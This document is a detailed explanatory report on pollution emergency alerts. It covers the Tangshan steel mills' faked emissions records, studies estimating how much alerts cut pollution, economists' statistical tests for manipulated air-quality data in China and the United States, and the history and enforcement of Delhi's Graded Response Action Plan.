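One of the mills, Tangshan Jinma, had help from the contractor that monitored its emissions. The contractor's employees destroyed monitoring devices and helped to invent the production records, according to Sixth Tone's *12 Arrested in Hebei for Fabricating Emission Data*. The alert was therefore on time and at a level that required cuts, but these mills gamed the proof of compliance. (Whether officials also manipulated the city's air readings is a separate question, which researchers have tested statistically.)

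The city fined each mill 1 million yuan, about $154,000, and revoked its discharge permit, according to *China’s steel city Tangshan vows to crack down on pollution*. The fine alone would have done little to deter them. Tangshan's roughly two dozen mills each made an estimated 16,000 tons of steel a day on average. At 4,500 yuan a ton, an average mill's sales would cover the fine in about 20 minutes.

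Other penalties were much heavier. Police detained 12 people, and *China jails almost 50 steel executives for faking emissions data* reported that courts later convicted staff from four companies, including Jinma, of interfering with monitoring devices that month. On March 19 the city ordered most of its mills to cut production by 30% to 50% until the end of the year and stationed officials at them, according to Caixin's *In Depth* (2021).

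The long cut also punished mills that had obeyed the alert. Caixin's sources thought the government wanted it partly to reduce carbon emissions, so the fraud may have been the occasion for a policy the government was already planning. A local planning official worried that steelmakers elsewhere would take Tangshan's customers.

Four mills out of two dozen is a high rate of fraud, but inspectors may have gone where they already suspected it. The fraud was exposed only when a national minister visited, which is more worrying. Hebei's environmental department admitted that the case had revealed shortcomings in its monitoring of polluters.

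### Fifty-seven cities

The best evidence that most factories do cut emissions during alerts comes from air pollution measurements. Dai and colleagues studied alerts in 57 northern Chinese cities from 2018 to 2022. They predicted what each city's pollution would have been without an alert, because alerts usually covered the whole region and neighboring cities could not serve as a comparison.

They first trained a computer model for each city on days without alerts, excluding the day before each alert and the three days after it. Each model estimated how pollution varied with the season, the day of the week, the long-term trend and weather such as wind, rain, temperature and the depth of the air layer near the ground. They then used the models to predict pollution on the alert days from the date and weather.

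A model trained this way has too few heavily polluted days in its training data, so it tends to underpredict pollution on the worst days. To correct for this, the researchers used data from 2013 to 2016, when alerts were rare. They removed a similar share of the dirtiest winter days, trained a model on the rest and compared its predictions for the removed days with actual pollution levels. The ratio between the two gave a correction factor for each city.

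Suppose the older model predicts 150 micrograms of PM2.5 for days that actually averaged 195. The correction factor is 195/150, or 1.3. If the newer model predicts 90 for an alert day in 2020, the corrected prediction is 117. A measured value of 73 then means the alert lowered PM2.5 by 44 micrograms, or 38%.

I chose those inputs to match the study's average result, a fall of 44 micrograms or about 38%. 

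The size of the effect depends heavily on the correction. With a factor of 1.2 instead of 1.3, the estimated fall on the same day would be 35 micrograms, and with no correction it would be only 17.

Across the cities, particulates fell by 20% to 40% during alerts. Nitrogen dioxide, which comes largely from traffic, fell by 5% to 25%. Sulfur dioxide changed little, because permanent controls on coal had already removed most of it. PM2.5 fell by about 49 micrograms in Hebei and 30 in Beijing, which has less heavy industry to shut down. Nitrogen dioxide fell more in Beijing, by roughly 25%, probably because of the city's driving bans.

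Dai and colleagues estimate that the alerts prevented about 54,000 early deaths over the five years. More than 80% of those deaths would have been in Hebei, Henan and Shandong, and only about 690 in Beijing. The large benefit from alerts outside the capital supports the case for the common standard of 2016.

The researchers calculated these deaths from the fall in PM2.5, not from death records. They assumed that each extra 10 micrograms raises the daily risk of death by 0.65%, which implies that an average alert lowered the risk by nearly 3%. Their margin of 6,000 deaths either way reflects only uncertainty about normal death rates. The published range for the 0.65% figure is 0.44% to 0.86%, which by itself would put the total between about 37,000 and 71,000.

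The correction factors could also be out of date. The researchers tested them by using factors from 2013 and 2014 to predict the worst days of 2015 and 2016. For most cities the error was under 10%, and the predictions were slightly low, which would understate the benefit. But that test spans only two years, and the study applies the factors up to nine years later, after the region had replaced or cleaned up many of its boilers and factories. If the worst days no longer stand out as much, the corrected predictions and the estimated benefit are both too high.

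If factories catch up on lost production after an alert, the study would also overstate the benefit, because it measures the improvement during alerts and does not subtract any rebound afterward. The lockdowns of early 2020 may also have inflated the apparent effect. Faked production records could not have inflated it, because the study used data on pollution in the air. The results were similar when the researchers used only ground station readings instead of their main dataset, which combines satellite and ground data. A fall of 38% is large enough that alerts probably did clean the air considerably, even if the true figure is well below that.

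The study found no clear improvement from red alerts over orange ones. Red alerts often follow several days of orange, by which time many factories have cut back and a lot of pollution has built up. Local officials may also enforce the two levels in much the same way. If so, making red alerts harder to trigger harmed Beijing's air quality less than critics feared, as long as the city still declared orange alerts.

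## Statistical tests for manipulated pollution readings, 2012 to 2022

A minister and inspectors exposed the fake production records in Tangshan by visiting the mills. False air readings are harder to expose because nobody can measure the same air again. Since about 2012, economists have instead looked for signs of manipulation in the data. Most of their evidence concerns annual targets, so it applies only partly to emergency alerts.

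### Too many days just under the limit

From 2000, large Chinese cities published a daily air pollution index, the forerunner of today's AQI. A day at 100 or below counted as a "blue-sky day", which for PM10 meant no more than 150 micrograms per cubic meter. The count affected officials' careers. In the central government's yearly environmental assessment, a city got 20 points for air quality if at least 85% of its days were blue-sky days, none if fewer than 30% were, and a proportional score in between. Within that range, ten extra blue-sky days added about one point. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2012) describes another incentive, a national "model city" award that required 80% blue-sky days from 2003 and 85% from 2007.

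Officials are most tempted to cheat when a reading is just over the limit, at 152 micrograms for example, because a tiny change makes the day count as a blue-sky day. The table shows a hypothetical year in two cities with identical air. In City B, officials lower the readings by a few micrograms on 11 of the days that are just over the limit.

| PM10, micrograms | Days in City A | Days in City B |
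|---|---|---|
| 121–130 | 24 | 24 |
| 131–140 | 22 | 22 |
| 141–150 (last blue-sky band) | 20 | 31 |
| 151–160 | 18 | 7 |
| 161–170 | 16 | 16 |
| 171–180 | 14 | 14 |

In City A, the number of days falls gradually as pollution readings rise. City B has unusually many days just under the limit, which economists call bunching, and unusually few just above it.

The test in *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2014) fits a smooth curve to the counts on each side of the limit and compares the heights of the two curves at the limit. The score is the logarithm of the right-hand height minus the logarithm of the left-hand height. If we roughly approximate these heights with the counts in the two nearest bands, City A scores ln(18/20), about −0.1, and City B scores ln(7/31), about −1.5. A score far below zero relative to its margin of error suggests that somebody moved days across the limit.

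Some bunching can come from real cuts in pollution. A city close to its target may shut factories for a few weeks, which cleans the air and adds days below the limit. But cities can't control the weather well enough to record 149 repeatedly and 151 almost never. Real cuts should therefore produce a hump below the limit without a sudden drop at it.

Ghanem and Zhang obtained confidential daily concentrations for 2001 to 2010 because the published index changes scale at 100 for some pollutants, which creates a gap there even in unmanipulated data. The test flagged 61 of 111 cities for PM10, compared with the five or six expected by chance. The flagged cities included Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing, but not Shanghai. The gaps disappeared when the researchers repeated the test at 100 or 200 micrograms, where cities had no reason to manipulate readings. The test also flagged fewer cities for sulfur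 dioxide, which seldom prevented a city from recording a blue-sky day.

They then compared 13 pairs of neighboring cities on days with the same weather and visibility. In nine pairs, the reported pollution differed more than it should have, mostly on clear days with little wind. On such days the wind does not disperse pollution, but the clear air makes it hard for residents to see that a reading is too low.

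The gap test misses some kinds of cheating. If a city subtracted 50 micrograms from every reading, the whole distribution would shift and no gap would appear. The test also measures how confident researchers can be that a gap exists, not how many days officials changed. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution Data* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) estimates that officials changed 4% to 16.8% of Beijing's reported blue-sky days, depending on the year.

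### Automated reporting

China's local environmental bureaus used to collect pollution readings and send them to the central government, which did not validate them. A bureau could report a lower number. It could also leave out the worst hours, because a daily PM10 average needed only 12 hours of data. From 2012 to 2014, China connected its monitors to a national network that sent readings to the central government in real time.

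*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) compared readings from just before and after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities. The equipment for measuring PM10 stayed the same, so a sudden jump would suggest that the people who had been handling the data had manipulated it. Reported PM10 rose by about 35 micrograms, roughly a third of the average reading after the switch, and the increase lasted. Neither satellite measurements of haze nor the monitors at US consulates showed a jump.

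Many cities made the switch on January 1, in the middle of the smoggy season, so the result depends partly on how well the researchers adjusted for the time of year. The same adjustment left no jump in the satellite data, which supports the adjustment. Cities could also have chosen their dates to hide past underreporting, but the 84 that switched at the government's deadline had a larger jump, 57 micrograms.

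The data were complete enough to test 74 cities separately. Of these, 33 had clearly been underreporting, and in 12 the jump was more than 75 micrograms. Those cities were doing much more than lowering a reading from 152 to 149, so the gap test had detected only part of the problem. Greenstone and colleagues found no bunching at the thresholds in the readings taken after automation.

The method also has gaps. Another 49 cities had published no PM10 data for more than two months before the switch, which made a clean comparison difficult. The monthly satellite data could have missed a change that lasted a few days. The minimum hours of data required for a daily average also rose from 12 to 20, although the researchers found that this could not explain the jump. Because a country automates its monitors only once, researchers cannot repeat the test when new suspicions arise.

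False readings probably affected how people protected themselves. Online searches for anti-haze masks roughly tripled after automation, rising most in cities that had underreported pollution. Publicity about air pollution increased at the same time, so the new readings may not explain the whole increase in searches.

### Missing days

In September 2013, associates of New Jersey's governor closed access lanes to the George Washington Bridge as political revenge, causing days of traffic jams. The closest official particle monitor, on the roof of a Jersey City firehouse, stopped reporting. PEER, a group that represents public environmental employees, said in its press release *Who Turned off Air Pollution Monitor During Bridge Closure?* that the outage began the night before the closures and lasted two and a half days. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*,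 found no data for 13 days, starting three days before the closures. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction.

A single outage can't show whether readings were manipulated, so Mu, Rubin and Zou looked at when the monitor failed in other years. The EPA judges whether American states meet federal air standards using monitors that the states run themselves. A monitor can usually miss up to a quarter of its scheduled days, and the EPA ignores the gaps when it calculates averages, so a state that skips its most polluted days looks cleaner than it is.

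An agency can skip monitoring on bad days only if it can predict them. Pollution alerts show which days it expected to be bad, because local agencies issue them from their own forecasts, often a day ahead. Researchers can therefore test for skipped days without knowing what the missing readings would have been. The alternative explanation, that missing data cause alerts, is also unlikely, because forecasters who use a monitor's data would probably issue fewer alerts if it missed the bad days.

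The Jersey City monitor normally produced data on 88% of days. On the first days of 21 alert episodes from 2007 to 2014, that rate fell by 28.6 percentage points, or about a third, so about six more of those days than usual had no data. To test whether this was chance, Mu and colleagues picked 21 random dates, measured the change in the week around each, and repeated this 5,000 times. A change as large as the real one appeared in 1.4% of the random sets.

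They then tested 1,359 monitors in 167 counties. About 160 had suspicious patterns, compared with roughly 70 expected by chance, so many of those flagged may be false positives. But 14 metropolitan areas accounted for 60% of the suspicious monitors, a higher concentration than expected by chance. In the Phoenix area the test flagged 23 of 86 monitors, while Chicago and Philadelphia had very few. The pattern was also more common in counties that had violated federal air standards and so had more to gain from missing data.

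EPA staff suggested to the researchers that agencies might be taking monitors offline for maintenance to prepare them for the bad air. The researchers replied that this made little sense as preparation, because the monitors then missed the peak. Bad weather might also damage equipment or keep technicians away, but models that used weather data could not predict which days would be missing. Overwork is harder to rule out, because an agency with few staff might neglect its monitors when an alert keeps everyone busy, and the dirtiest counties have the most alerts. The evidence justifies inspecting these monitors but is too weak to accuse a particular agency.

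### Cleaner air one day in six

Many American particle monitors run only every sixth day. The EPA has estimated the cost at about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily monitoring. The monitored day moves through the week, so the sample should be representative as long as nobody reacts to the schedule. However, the EPA publishes the whole year's schedule in advance.

In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to compare air pollution on monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013. The air was 1.6% dirtier on unmonitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. When a county's PM2.5 in the previous month had been above the annual standard, the gap was more than 7%. When pollution had been far below the standard, there was no gap.

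Zou found no such difference around monitors that ran every day, or around monitors for toxic pollutants that mostly followed the six-day schedule but had no legal limit to enforce. When a six-day monitor closed permanently, the difference disappeared because pollution rose on the days that had been monitored. These results make a natural cause very unlikely.

It is less clear who was responsible. Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood-product plants, which typically use about 60% of their capacity and can easily move production to another day. But a single plant usually doesn't know how close its county is to breaking the standard, while the local air agency does. Zou therefore looked at 6,232 public warnings that asked residents to drive less and save energy. They were 10% more likely to start on a monitored day. By Zou's estimate, the schedule influenced about 100 of them.

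The satellite passes over at about 10:30 in the morning and measures haze in the whole column of air, not just near the ground. This adds error, but the error should be similar on monitored and unmonitored days, so it probably can't explain the gap.

Part-time monitoring can also fail in an emergency when nobody is cheating. In June 2019, explosions set fire to an oil refinery in Philadelphia on a day when the nearest monitor for hazardous chemicals was off, according to Undark's *To Skirt Air Pollution Oversight, States Can Play Hide and Seek*. City officials had little data but told residents there was no immediate danger.

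### Cleaning around the monitor

Automation made it much harder for Chinese officials to alter readings after measurement, but they could still interfere with the air entering monitors. According to Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017), police in Xi'an arrested five environmental officials for stuffing cotton yarn into the pipes of air-quality detectors, among other acts of sabotage. China's top court and prosecutors then moved to make such tampering a crime.

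A less risky method is to clean the air near the monitor. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, used satellite estimates of PM2.5 to compare places close to monitors with places farther away, before and after automation. Before automation, pollution followed similar trends in both. Afterward, it was 3.2% lower within three kilometers of a monitor than in unmonitored areas. The effect on whole cities was too small to distinguish from zero.

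The researchers' own summary, *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets* (2025), describes how cities did it. They often put the policy in writing. The researchers found 121 government documents from 72 cities that called for measures near monitors, such as traffic restrictions, limits on coal and dust control. Satellites also detected 10% less industrial activity near the monitors and higher humidity there, which would fit with officials spraying water. (Critics have made similar complaints about monitors in Delhi.)

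Some of this cleaning was worthwhile. Monitors tend to be in built-up areas where many people live, so a mayor could reasonably start there. But higher officials use the monitors to judge the whole city, even though its outskirts may have been no cleaner. The satellite estimates also have errors, which matter more for a difference of 3% than for a jump of a third.

### Annual targets and emergency triggers

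An official who falsifies data to meet an annual target has to change many readings slightly, which leaves a pattern that researchers can find. To avoid an emergency alert, the official may need to change only one reading or forecast. With only a few alerts a year, collecting enough cases for a convincing test could take decades. Even in Jersey City, where there were 21 episodes to study, the result depended on about six days.

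The Chinese studies provide only indirect evidence about alerts. Reporting 149 micrograms instead of 152 gains a city a blue-sky day but would not prevent a red alert, which is for much worse air. Underreporting by 75 micrograms could prevent one, but those readings mostly date from before cities had their current alert plans. The cleaning around monitors was also a response to longer-term pollution targets.

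The Jersey City alerts were based on forecasts and went out even when the monitor was off, so the missing data mainly affected the long-term average. But some triggers, such as Allegheny County's warnings, depend on a reading from an official monitor and might not work at all if that monitor were off.

Zou's finding about public warnings is the most relevant to emergency triggers, because the authority that issued the warnings seems to have timed them around the monitoring schedule. Residents were slightly less likely to get a warning on a day when no monitor would record the pollution. However, these warnings were voluntary, and the schedule affected fewer than 2% of them.

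None of these studies tested whether suspiciously many days fell just below an alert threshold. Mu and colleagues plotted the forecasts behind American alerts and found clusters at index values of 100 and 150, where the official color changes. But they had forecasts only for days with an alert, so the plot can't show how many forecasts were 99. Researchers would also need the forecasts for days without an alert, which agencies could easily keep and publish.

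### Remedies and ways around them

Automation has the best evidence behind it, since it ended much of China's underreporting almost immediately. But it did not remove the incentive to manipulate data. The cities that had manipulated their data most before automation also had the largest differences between monitored and unmonitored areas afterward. In 2016 the central government transferred data collection from city governments to outside contractors. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* examines whether cities could win these contractors over. The risk is real, since a monitoring contractor in Tangshan helped a steel mill fake its records.

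Satellites can check areas that have no monitors, and local officials can't tamper with them. But a factory could avoid a satellite that passes in the morning by running at night. Pollution estimates from satellites also contain a lot of error. Meredith Fowlie, an economist who has studied these estimates, described them to Undark as "informed guesses". They are better for finding suspicious monitors afterward than for deciding whether to close schools the next day.

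Independent sensors on the ground can give hourly readings. The US embassy in Beijing began publishing its own in 2008, and they were usually higher than the official figures, which put pressure on the government to improve its data. RT Magazine's *Local Monitoring Stations Under-Report Air Pollution in China* describes a later study that found significant differences between local and American monitors in five cities. But if officials know where an independent sensor is, they can clean the air around it too. Yang and colleagues recommend adding mobile monitors and large numbers of small ones, because cleaning the air around them all would be much harder. But small sensors are usually less accurate, so officials could dismiss an inconvenient reading as an error.

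More frequent monitoring seems to help. Around monitors that ran every third day, Zou found a gap of less than 0.3% between pollution on monitored and unmonitored days, too small to distinguish from zero. A random schedule would be harder to anticipate, but technicians need notice to change the filters, and they often work for the agencies that want good results. Continuous monitors would solve this problem, but Zou calculated that at the current pace the United States would not finish switching its PM2.5 network to them until 2035.

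Mu and colleagues suggest filling gaps in the data with estimates from nearby monitors or satellites. The US acid rain program uses a harsher rule for power plants. If a plant's hourly sulfur dioxide records are less than 90% complete, regulators can fill the gaps with the highest value from the previous 720 hours. The plants now record more than 99% of hours. An alert system could similarly treat a monitor that stops reporting as above the threshold until someone shows otherwise. This would sometimes close factories because of a broken instrument, so the system would need a backup monitor or a quick way to check. Officials could still get around the rule by keeping the monitor running and spraying the street beside it.

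## Delhi's Graded Response Action Plan, 2017 to 2026

Delhi officials, like Chinese ones, have been accused of spraying water beside air quality monitors to improve the readings. In Delhi, those readings determine which stage of the Graded Response Action Plan (GRAP) applies. Unlike the other alert systems, GRAP is enforced by a court.

In 1985 M.C. Mehta, an environmental lawyer, sued the Indian government over Delhi's polluted air, and the Supreme Court was still hearing the case 40 years later. On the court's directions, the environment ministry issued the plan in January 2017, two months after one of the city's worst smogs. In a letter that month, quoted in The Hindu, the ministry called it "an evolving plan", to be adjusted with experience.

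The plan covers the National Capital Region, made up of Delhi and parts of three neighboring states. A national body, the Commission for Air Quality Management, has run it since late 2020. One of the commission's sub-committees declares each stage, and Delhi's chief minister has no power to do so.

The stages and measures in the table come from the November 2025 schedule attached to CAQM's *Implementation of the Graded Response Action Plan (GRAP)* (2025). "Hybrid" classes let families choose between school and online lessons.

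| Stage | Delhi's AQI | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| I, "poor" | 201–300 | Dust control at building sites, road sweeping, no burning of waste, penalties for visibly smoking vehicles |
| II, "very poor" | 301–400 | Daily sweeping and water spraying, limits on diesel generators, higher parking fees, no older diesel buses from neighboring states |
| III, "severe" | 401–450 | Most dusty construction stops, stone crushers and mines close, older cars stay off the roads, hybrid classes up to grade 5 |
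| IV, "severe+" | Above 450 | Most older diesel trucks may not enter Delhi, public works such as highways also stop, hybrid classes for most older pupils |

Each stage adds to the ones below it, but some measures are weaker than they look. Stage I lists 31 actions, many of which only require officials to enforce laws that apply all year. At Stage IV, state governments "may consider" closing colleges or imposing alternate-day driving, but neither is required. Responsibility is also divided among many offices. The commission addressed its 2025 order to 140 of them, from chief secretaries to power plant engineers.

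The schedule has no rule for ending a stage. The commission decides case by case, but in 2024 the court took over that decision.

### Two hours short in 2021

The plan originally used pollutant concentrations instead of the AQI. Its top level, "emergency", began when PM2.5 stayed above 300 micrograms per cubic meter for 48 hours. (There was a similar test for PM10.)

In November 2021, Delhi's air was "severe" on eight of the ten days after Diwali, a Hindu festival when many people set off fireworks. The authorities took no emergency measures under the plan. The Hindu reported that PM2.5 had stayed above 300 for 46 hours from November 11 to 13, two hours short of the 48 that the rule required.

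Officials had followed the rule as written, but they had not always interpreted it so strictly. On October 8, 2020, when the AQI was still "poor", they announced that higher-level measures would start a week later because they expected the air to get worse. An official told The Hindu that there had also been a forecast in 2021, though not of air so bad, and that emergency measures were "not an easy call" because many people would lose work.

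On November 13 the Supreme Court criticized the national and state governments, and later that day the chief minister closed schools and stopped construction. Both measures were on the plan's emergency list, but the chief minister had to order them separately. On November 24 the court asked the commission to act on forecasts.

The commission rewrote the plan in 2022. It replaced the concentrations with the four AQI stages, dropped the 48-hour wait and said that forecasts should trigger the higher stages about three days ahead. The new top threshold, an AQI of 450, corresponds to about 315 micrograms of PM2.5 on India's scale, slightly above the old threshold of 300 micrograms (an AQI of about 438). Dropping the wait mattered far more than raising the threshold, because under the old rule emergency-level air had to last two days before the measures began.

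### What happened at each test

The table lists the best-documented tests of the plan. The AQI is the average across the city's monitoring stations, usually over the 24 hours ending at 4 p.m.

| Date | Reading | Response | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 8, 2020 | AQI "poor" | Officials announce higher-level measures for October 15 | Early |
| November 11–13, 2021 | PM2.5 above 300 for 46 hours | No emergency measures | Two hours short of the trigger |
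| Probably January 26, 2024 | AQI 409 | Commission decides to wait before Stage III | Not declared |
| November 13, 2024 | AQI 418 | Stage III starts on November 15 | About two days late |
| November 17, 2024 | AQI passes 450 in the evening | Stage IV starts the next morning | Prompt, but not in advance |
| December 16, 2024 | AQI 379, then above 400 at night | Stages III and IV on the same day | Early by the published schedule |
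| November 11, 2025 | AQI about 425 | Stage III on the same day | Prompt, but not in advance |
| December 13, 2025 | AQI 401 in the morning, 441 by evening | Stage III, then Stage IV | Early for Stage IV |
| October 28, 2026 | AQI above 300, then 344 the next day | Stage II starts on November 2 | Five days late |
| November 6, 2026 | AQI 382 | Stage III on the same day | Early |

The commission has acted early several times, but it has had the most trouble when the AQI has just passed a threshold and forecasters expect it to fall again.

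Delhi's AQI reached 409 on a foggy Friday, most likely January 26, 2024. NDTV reported that it had passed 400 for the second time in three days, a level that required Stage III. The sub-committee held an emergency meeting, noted that forecasters expected the air to improve from that day, and decided to "monitor the situation". The 2022 revision had introduced forecasts so that officials could act before the air became severe, but in this case the sub-committee used a forecast as a reason not to act when the air was already severe.

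Their reasoning had some merit, because Stage III stops building work across a region of tens of millions of people, and an order that starts as the wind picks up costs workers their wages for little benefit. But air pollution forecasts are often wrong, and a trigger that officials can suspend whenever they expect improvement is close to discretionary. The 2025 schedule is stricter. If the AQI passes a threshold that forecasters did not expect it to reach, the commission must declare the stage "with immediate effect", at least for the measures that can start at once.

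### The court takes over

In November 2024 the commission again waited to escalate. The AQI passed 400 on November 13, and Stage III took effect on the morning of November 15. By November 18, when Stage IV started, the AQI was above 490, among the highest readings since the index began.

That day two Supreme Court judges, Abhay Oka and Augustine Masih, asked why Stage III had come so late. The government's lawyer said officials had been watching to see whether the AQI would dip. "How can you wait for three days?" the court replied, according to NDTV. The delay was closer to two days according to the daily bulletins, but the judges' objection would still apply. SCC Online's *[Delhi Air Pollution] Supreme Court orders suspension of physical classes* reports that waiting for the air to improve violated a 2018 Supreme Court order requiring preventive measures.

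The court then barred the authorities from going below Stage IV without its permission, even if the AQI fell below 300. It kept Stage IV in force until December 5. By the start of December the AQI was below 300, a level that normally triggers only Stage I.

When the judges lifted the bar, they told the commission to impose Stage III whenever the AQI passed 350 and Stage IV whenever it passed 400, about 50 points below the plan's own thresholds. The commission followed the lower thresholds on December 16, declaring Stage III and, a few hours later, Stage IV.

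However, the published schedule still had the old thresholds, and the court's stricter ones lasted about one winter. In November 2025 the AQI was above 350 on the 9th and 10th, but the commission did not declare Stage III until the AQI passed 400 on the 11th.

### The revision of November 2025

On November 17, 2025, the commission proposed changes to the plan. Two days later, the court encouraged the commission to act early after consulting those affected. The sub-committee consulted them on November 20, and the new schedule took effect on November 21.

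The revision moved measures down a stage and left the AQI bands unchanged. Extra buses and trains, public warnings, better traffic control and steps to prevent power cuts went from Stage II to Stage I. Staggered hours for government offices went from Stage III to Stage II. Running offices at half staff, with everyone else working from home, went from Stage IV to Stage III.

Business Today's *Delhi air pollution* (2025) wrongly reported that the rules for half-staffed offices would now start at an AQI of 301. Those rules fall under Stage III, which still begins at 401. With four stages and dozens of measures, the plan is evidently hard even for journalists to follow, and the people who have to obey it are probably no better informed.

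The changes were sensible but mild. Running more buses at an AQI of 210 instead of 310 costs little and gives people an alternative before officials restrict their cars. But the outright bans, such as those on construction and trucks, kept the same AQI thresholds. The rule on office staffing only required governments to "take a decision", so they could comply by deciding to do nothing.

In September 2026 the commission tightened the plan again by removing exemptions for older goods vehicles at Stage III and for older trucks at Stage IV, according to Hindustan Times' *BS-IV and below vehicles no more exempt from Delhi-NCR pollution curbs* (2026). The 2025 schedule had let such vehicles run if they carried essential goods. The new rule should be easier to enforce, because police at a checkpoint can read a truck's emission standard from its papers much faster than they can decide whether its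 cargo is essential.

### Restrictions by calendar

On October 30, 2026, the commission changed its approach and ordered offices in Delhi and several nearby districts to work with half their staff from November 5 to 20, whatever the AQI. The order also restricted dusty construction across the region. Bajwa (2026), in *CAQM orders 50% WFH for Delhi-NCR offices, restricts construction activities*, reports that the commission chose these dates because pollution had historically peaked then.

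Unlike a trigger, a fixed date requires no declaration or forecast, and officials can't put off the restrictions in the hope that wind will clear the air. It also gives builders and employers notice. But the restrictions apply on clean days too, and they don't cover bad air in December or January, when Delhi has often reached Stage IV.

The commission was late in declaring Stage II while it was planning for November. The AQI passed 300 on October 28 and reached 344 the next day. It then fell to 117 on October 31 before rising to 324 on November 2, when the commission declared Stage II (Mufti, 2026, *GRAP-3 curbs imposed across Delhi-NCR as air quality set to slip*). If the commission was waiting for the air to improve, it was right to expect that. But it should have declared Stage II by October 28 under the 2025 wording, and Stage II includes nothing as costly as a construction ban.

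The commission moved much faster four days later, on November 6, two days before Diwali. The AQI was 382, and government forecasters expected severe air from the 7th to the 9th. The commission declared Stage III without waiting for the AQI to reach 401, which is how the 2022 revision was meant to work. The declaration was still late in one respect, because 26 monitoring stations were already above 400. The trigger uses the city average, so people in Punjabi Bagh, where the AQI was 448, had been breathing severe air under Stage II.

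The early declaration also changed less than it would have a year earlier, because the calendar order had already restricted offices and construction from November 5. Stage III mainly added limits on older cars, the closure of crushers and mines, and hybrid classes for younger children.

*Stopgap Pollution Curbs Have Failed* (Singh, 2026) reported that at a pollution hearing that same Friday, a Supreme Court bench under Chief Justice Surya Kant called temporary restrictions on vehicles and construction "old, tried and failed". Hindustan Times' *SC calls for pollution fight to become people’s movement* (2026) reported that the court did not think repeated judicial directions would solve the problem either. The court had demanded these restrictions two years earlier and approved an expanded version of them in 2025.

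The commission now takes longer to relax the measures than it once took to impose them. It lifted Stage III on November 17, when the AQI was 204 and forecasters expected poor or very poor air. Prokerala's *CAQM revokes GRAP III in Delhi NCR, curbs on construction, demolition continue* (2026) notes that the October order stayed in force, so most builders gained nothing. Stage II was still in force on November 26 at an AQI of 226, according to Outlook India's *Delhi AQI Stays 'Poor' At 226 As GRAP Stage II Continues* (2026).

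### Trucks, building sites and wages

The best evidence on whether anyone carried out the measures comes from court inspections in November 2024. Stage IV barred most trucks from entering Delhi. The court learned that trucks could enter at 113 points and that the authorities had cameras at only 13 of them. It appointed 13 lawyers as court commissioners to visit the entry points, and they found trucks getting through and police who lacked clear instructions. The court concluded that officials had seriously failed to enforce the ban and told the commission to take action against those responsible.

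A ban that is poorly enforced at most entry points may still deter some drivers, so the inspections don't prove that Stage IV was useless. But the city had declared its highest level of emergency, and the authorities could not show that they were enforcing the main measure Stage IV added. Without the inspections, the official record would have shown only that Stage IV was in force.

Compliance with the construction ban is harder to judge. The commission sends out inspection teams and closes offending sites. When it lifted Stage III in November 2025, sites with individual closure notices had to stay shut until it allowed them to reopen. The closures show some enforcement but give little indication of how many other sites kept working, and regulators were short of staff to inspect sites. In 2025 the court objected that more than half of the posts at Delhi's pollution control agency were vacant.

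India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, reported in 2025 that testing centers had in earlier years given pollution certificates to about 108,000 vehicles whose emissions were over the legal limit. Under Stage I of the plan, police must check these certificates strictly, but the checks do little good if the certificates are wrong.

Schools have generally closed when ordered to, though often because the court intervened. In December 2021, the Delhi government shut them within hours of the judges asking why they were open. In November 2024, the court suspended in-person classes for all pupils. A week later it asked the commission to reconsider, because many children were missing their free midday meal, couldn't study online and didn't have clean air at home. The commission switched to hybrid classes, which are now the standard response. A school can comply fully with a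 hybrid order while most of its pupils still attend in person, so the measure probably better protects children whose families have computers and air purifiers.

The plan has hurt construction workers the most. The court ordered the region's governments to support them from a fund that builders pay into. By early December 2024, when the construction ban had lasted more than two weeks, Delhi had given about 90,000 registered workers 2,000 rupees each, out of a promised 8,000. At the minimum wage of roughly 700 rupees a day, that replaced about three days' pay, and the full 8,000 would replace eleven or twelve. Delhi agreed to pay the rest only after the court summoned the city's chief secretary and threatened contempt proceedings. In December 2025 the city promised registered workers 10,000 rupees, but many workers have never registered and get nothing.

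Compensation also affects whether officials honor the trigger. In 2021 an official cited lost work as a reason for holding back, but that reason is much weaker if workers are compensated within days.

### The disputed monitors

Critics of the readings say that officials spray water near monitors, that data go missing on the worst nights, and that the index cannot show how bad the worst pollution is because it stops at 500.

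Water trucks spray near monitoring stations. In October 2025 opposition politicians published videos of trucks working around the station at Anand Vihar, one of the most polluted places in the city, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court the following month. The government answered that trucks spray all over Delhi. The plan partly supports this defence, because Stage II requires daily spraying "especially at hotspots" and Anand Vihar is an official hotspot. Trucks there may therefore be following the plan. Showing gaming would require comparing how often trucks visit streets with monitors and equally dusty streets without them, but the city does not publish the trucks' routes.

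Spraying probably has little effect on the city average. If it lowered the index by 10% at 5 of 39 stations, the average would fall by a little over 1%, for example from 405 to 400. That would be enough to avoid Stage III on a borderline day but not on a very bad one.

No one disputes that data have gone missing. A lawyer assisting the Supreme Court told it that only 9 of 37 stations had worked continuously on Diwali in 2025. On Diwali night in 2026, several stations stopped reporting at the peak, according to The New Indian Express' *Delhi AQI data under scrutiny as monitoring stations go offline* (2026). By November 10, two days later, the agency that runs the stations had filled in most of the gaps, and the new figures showed sharp spikes, according to The New Indian Express' *Delhi's updated Diwali air quality data reveals sharp pollution spikes* (2026).

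The late data count against deliberate concealment, since an official who wanted to hide the spikes would be unlikely to have published them so soon. A transmission fault is a simpler explanation. But this was the second year running, and even accidental gaps matter because the commission has to decide on the readings it has at the time. Deccan Chronicle's *Delhi Records Most Polluted Diwali In Five Years, AQI At 371* (2026) reports that the official AQI for Diwali 2026 was 371, the highest for the festival in five years. The daily average runs to 4 p.m., so that figure left out most of the evening's fireworks. They counted toward the next day's average, the one the missing readings would have affected.

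In a hypothetical case, 30 stations have an AQI of 385 and nine others have 480. The city average is 407, which triggers Stage III. If the nine most polluted stations stop reporting, the average falls to 385 and the city stays at Stage II. A station can also miss its most polluted hours and still count toward the average, since it needs only 16 hours of data a day.

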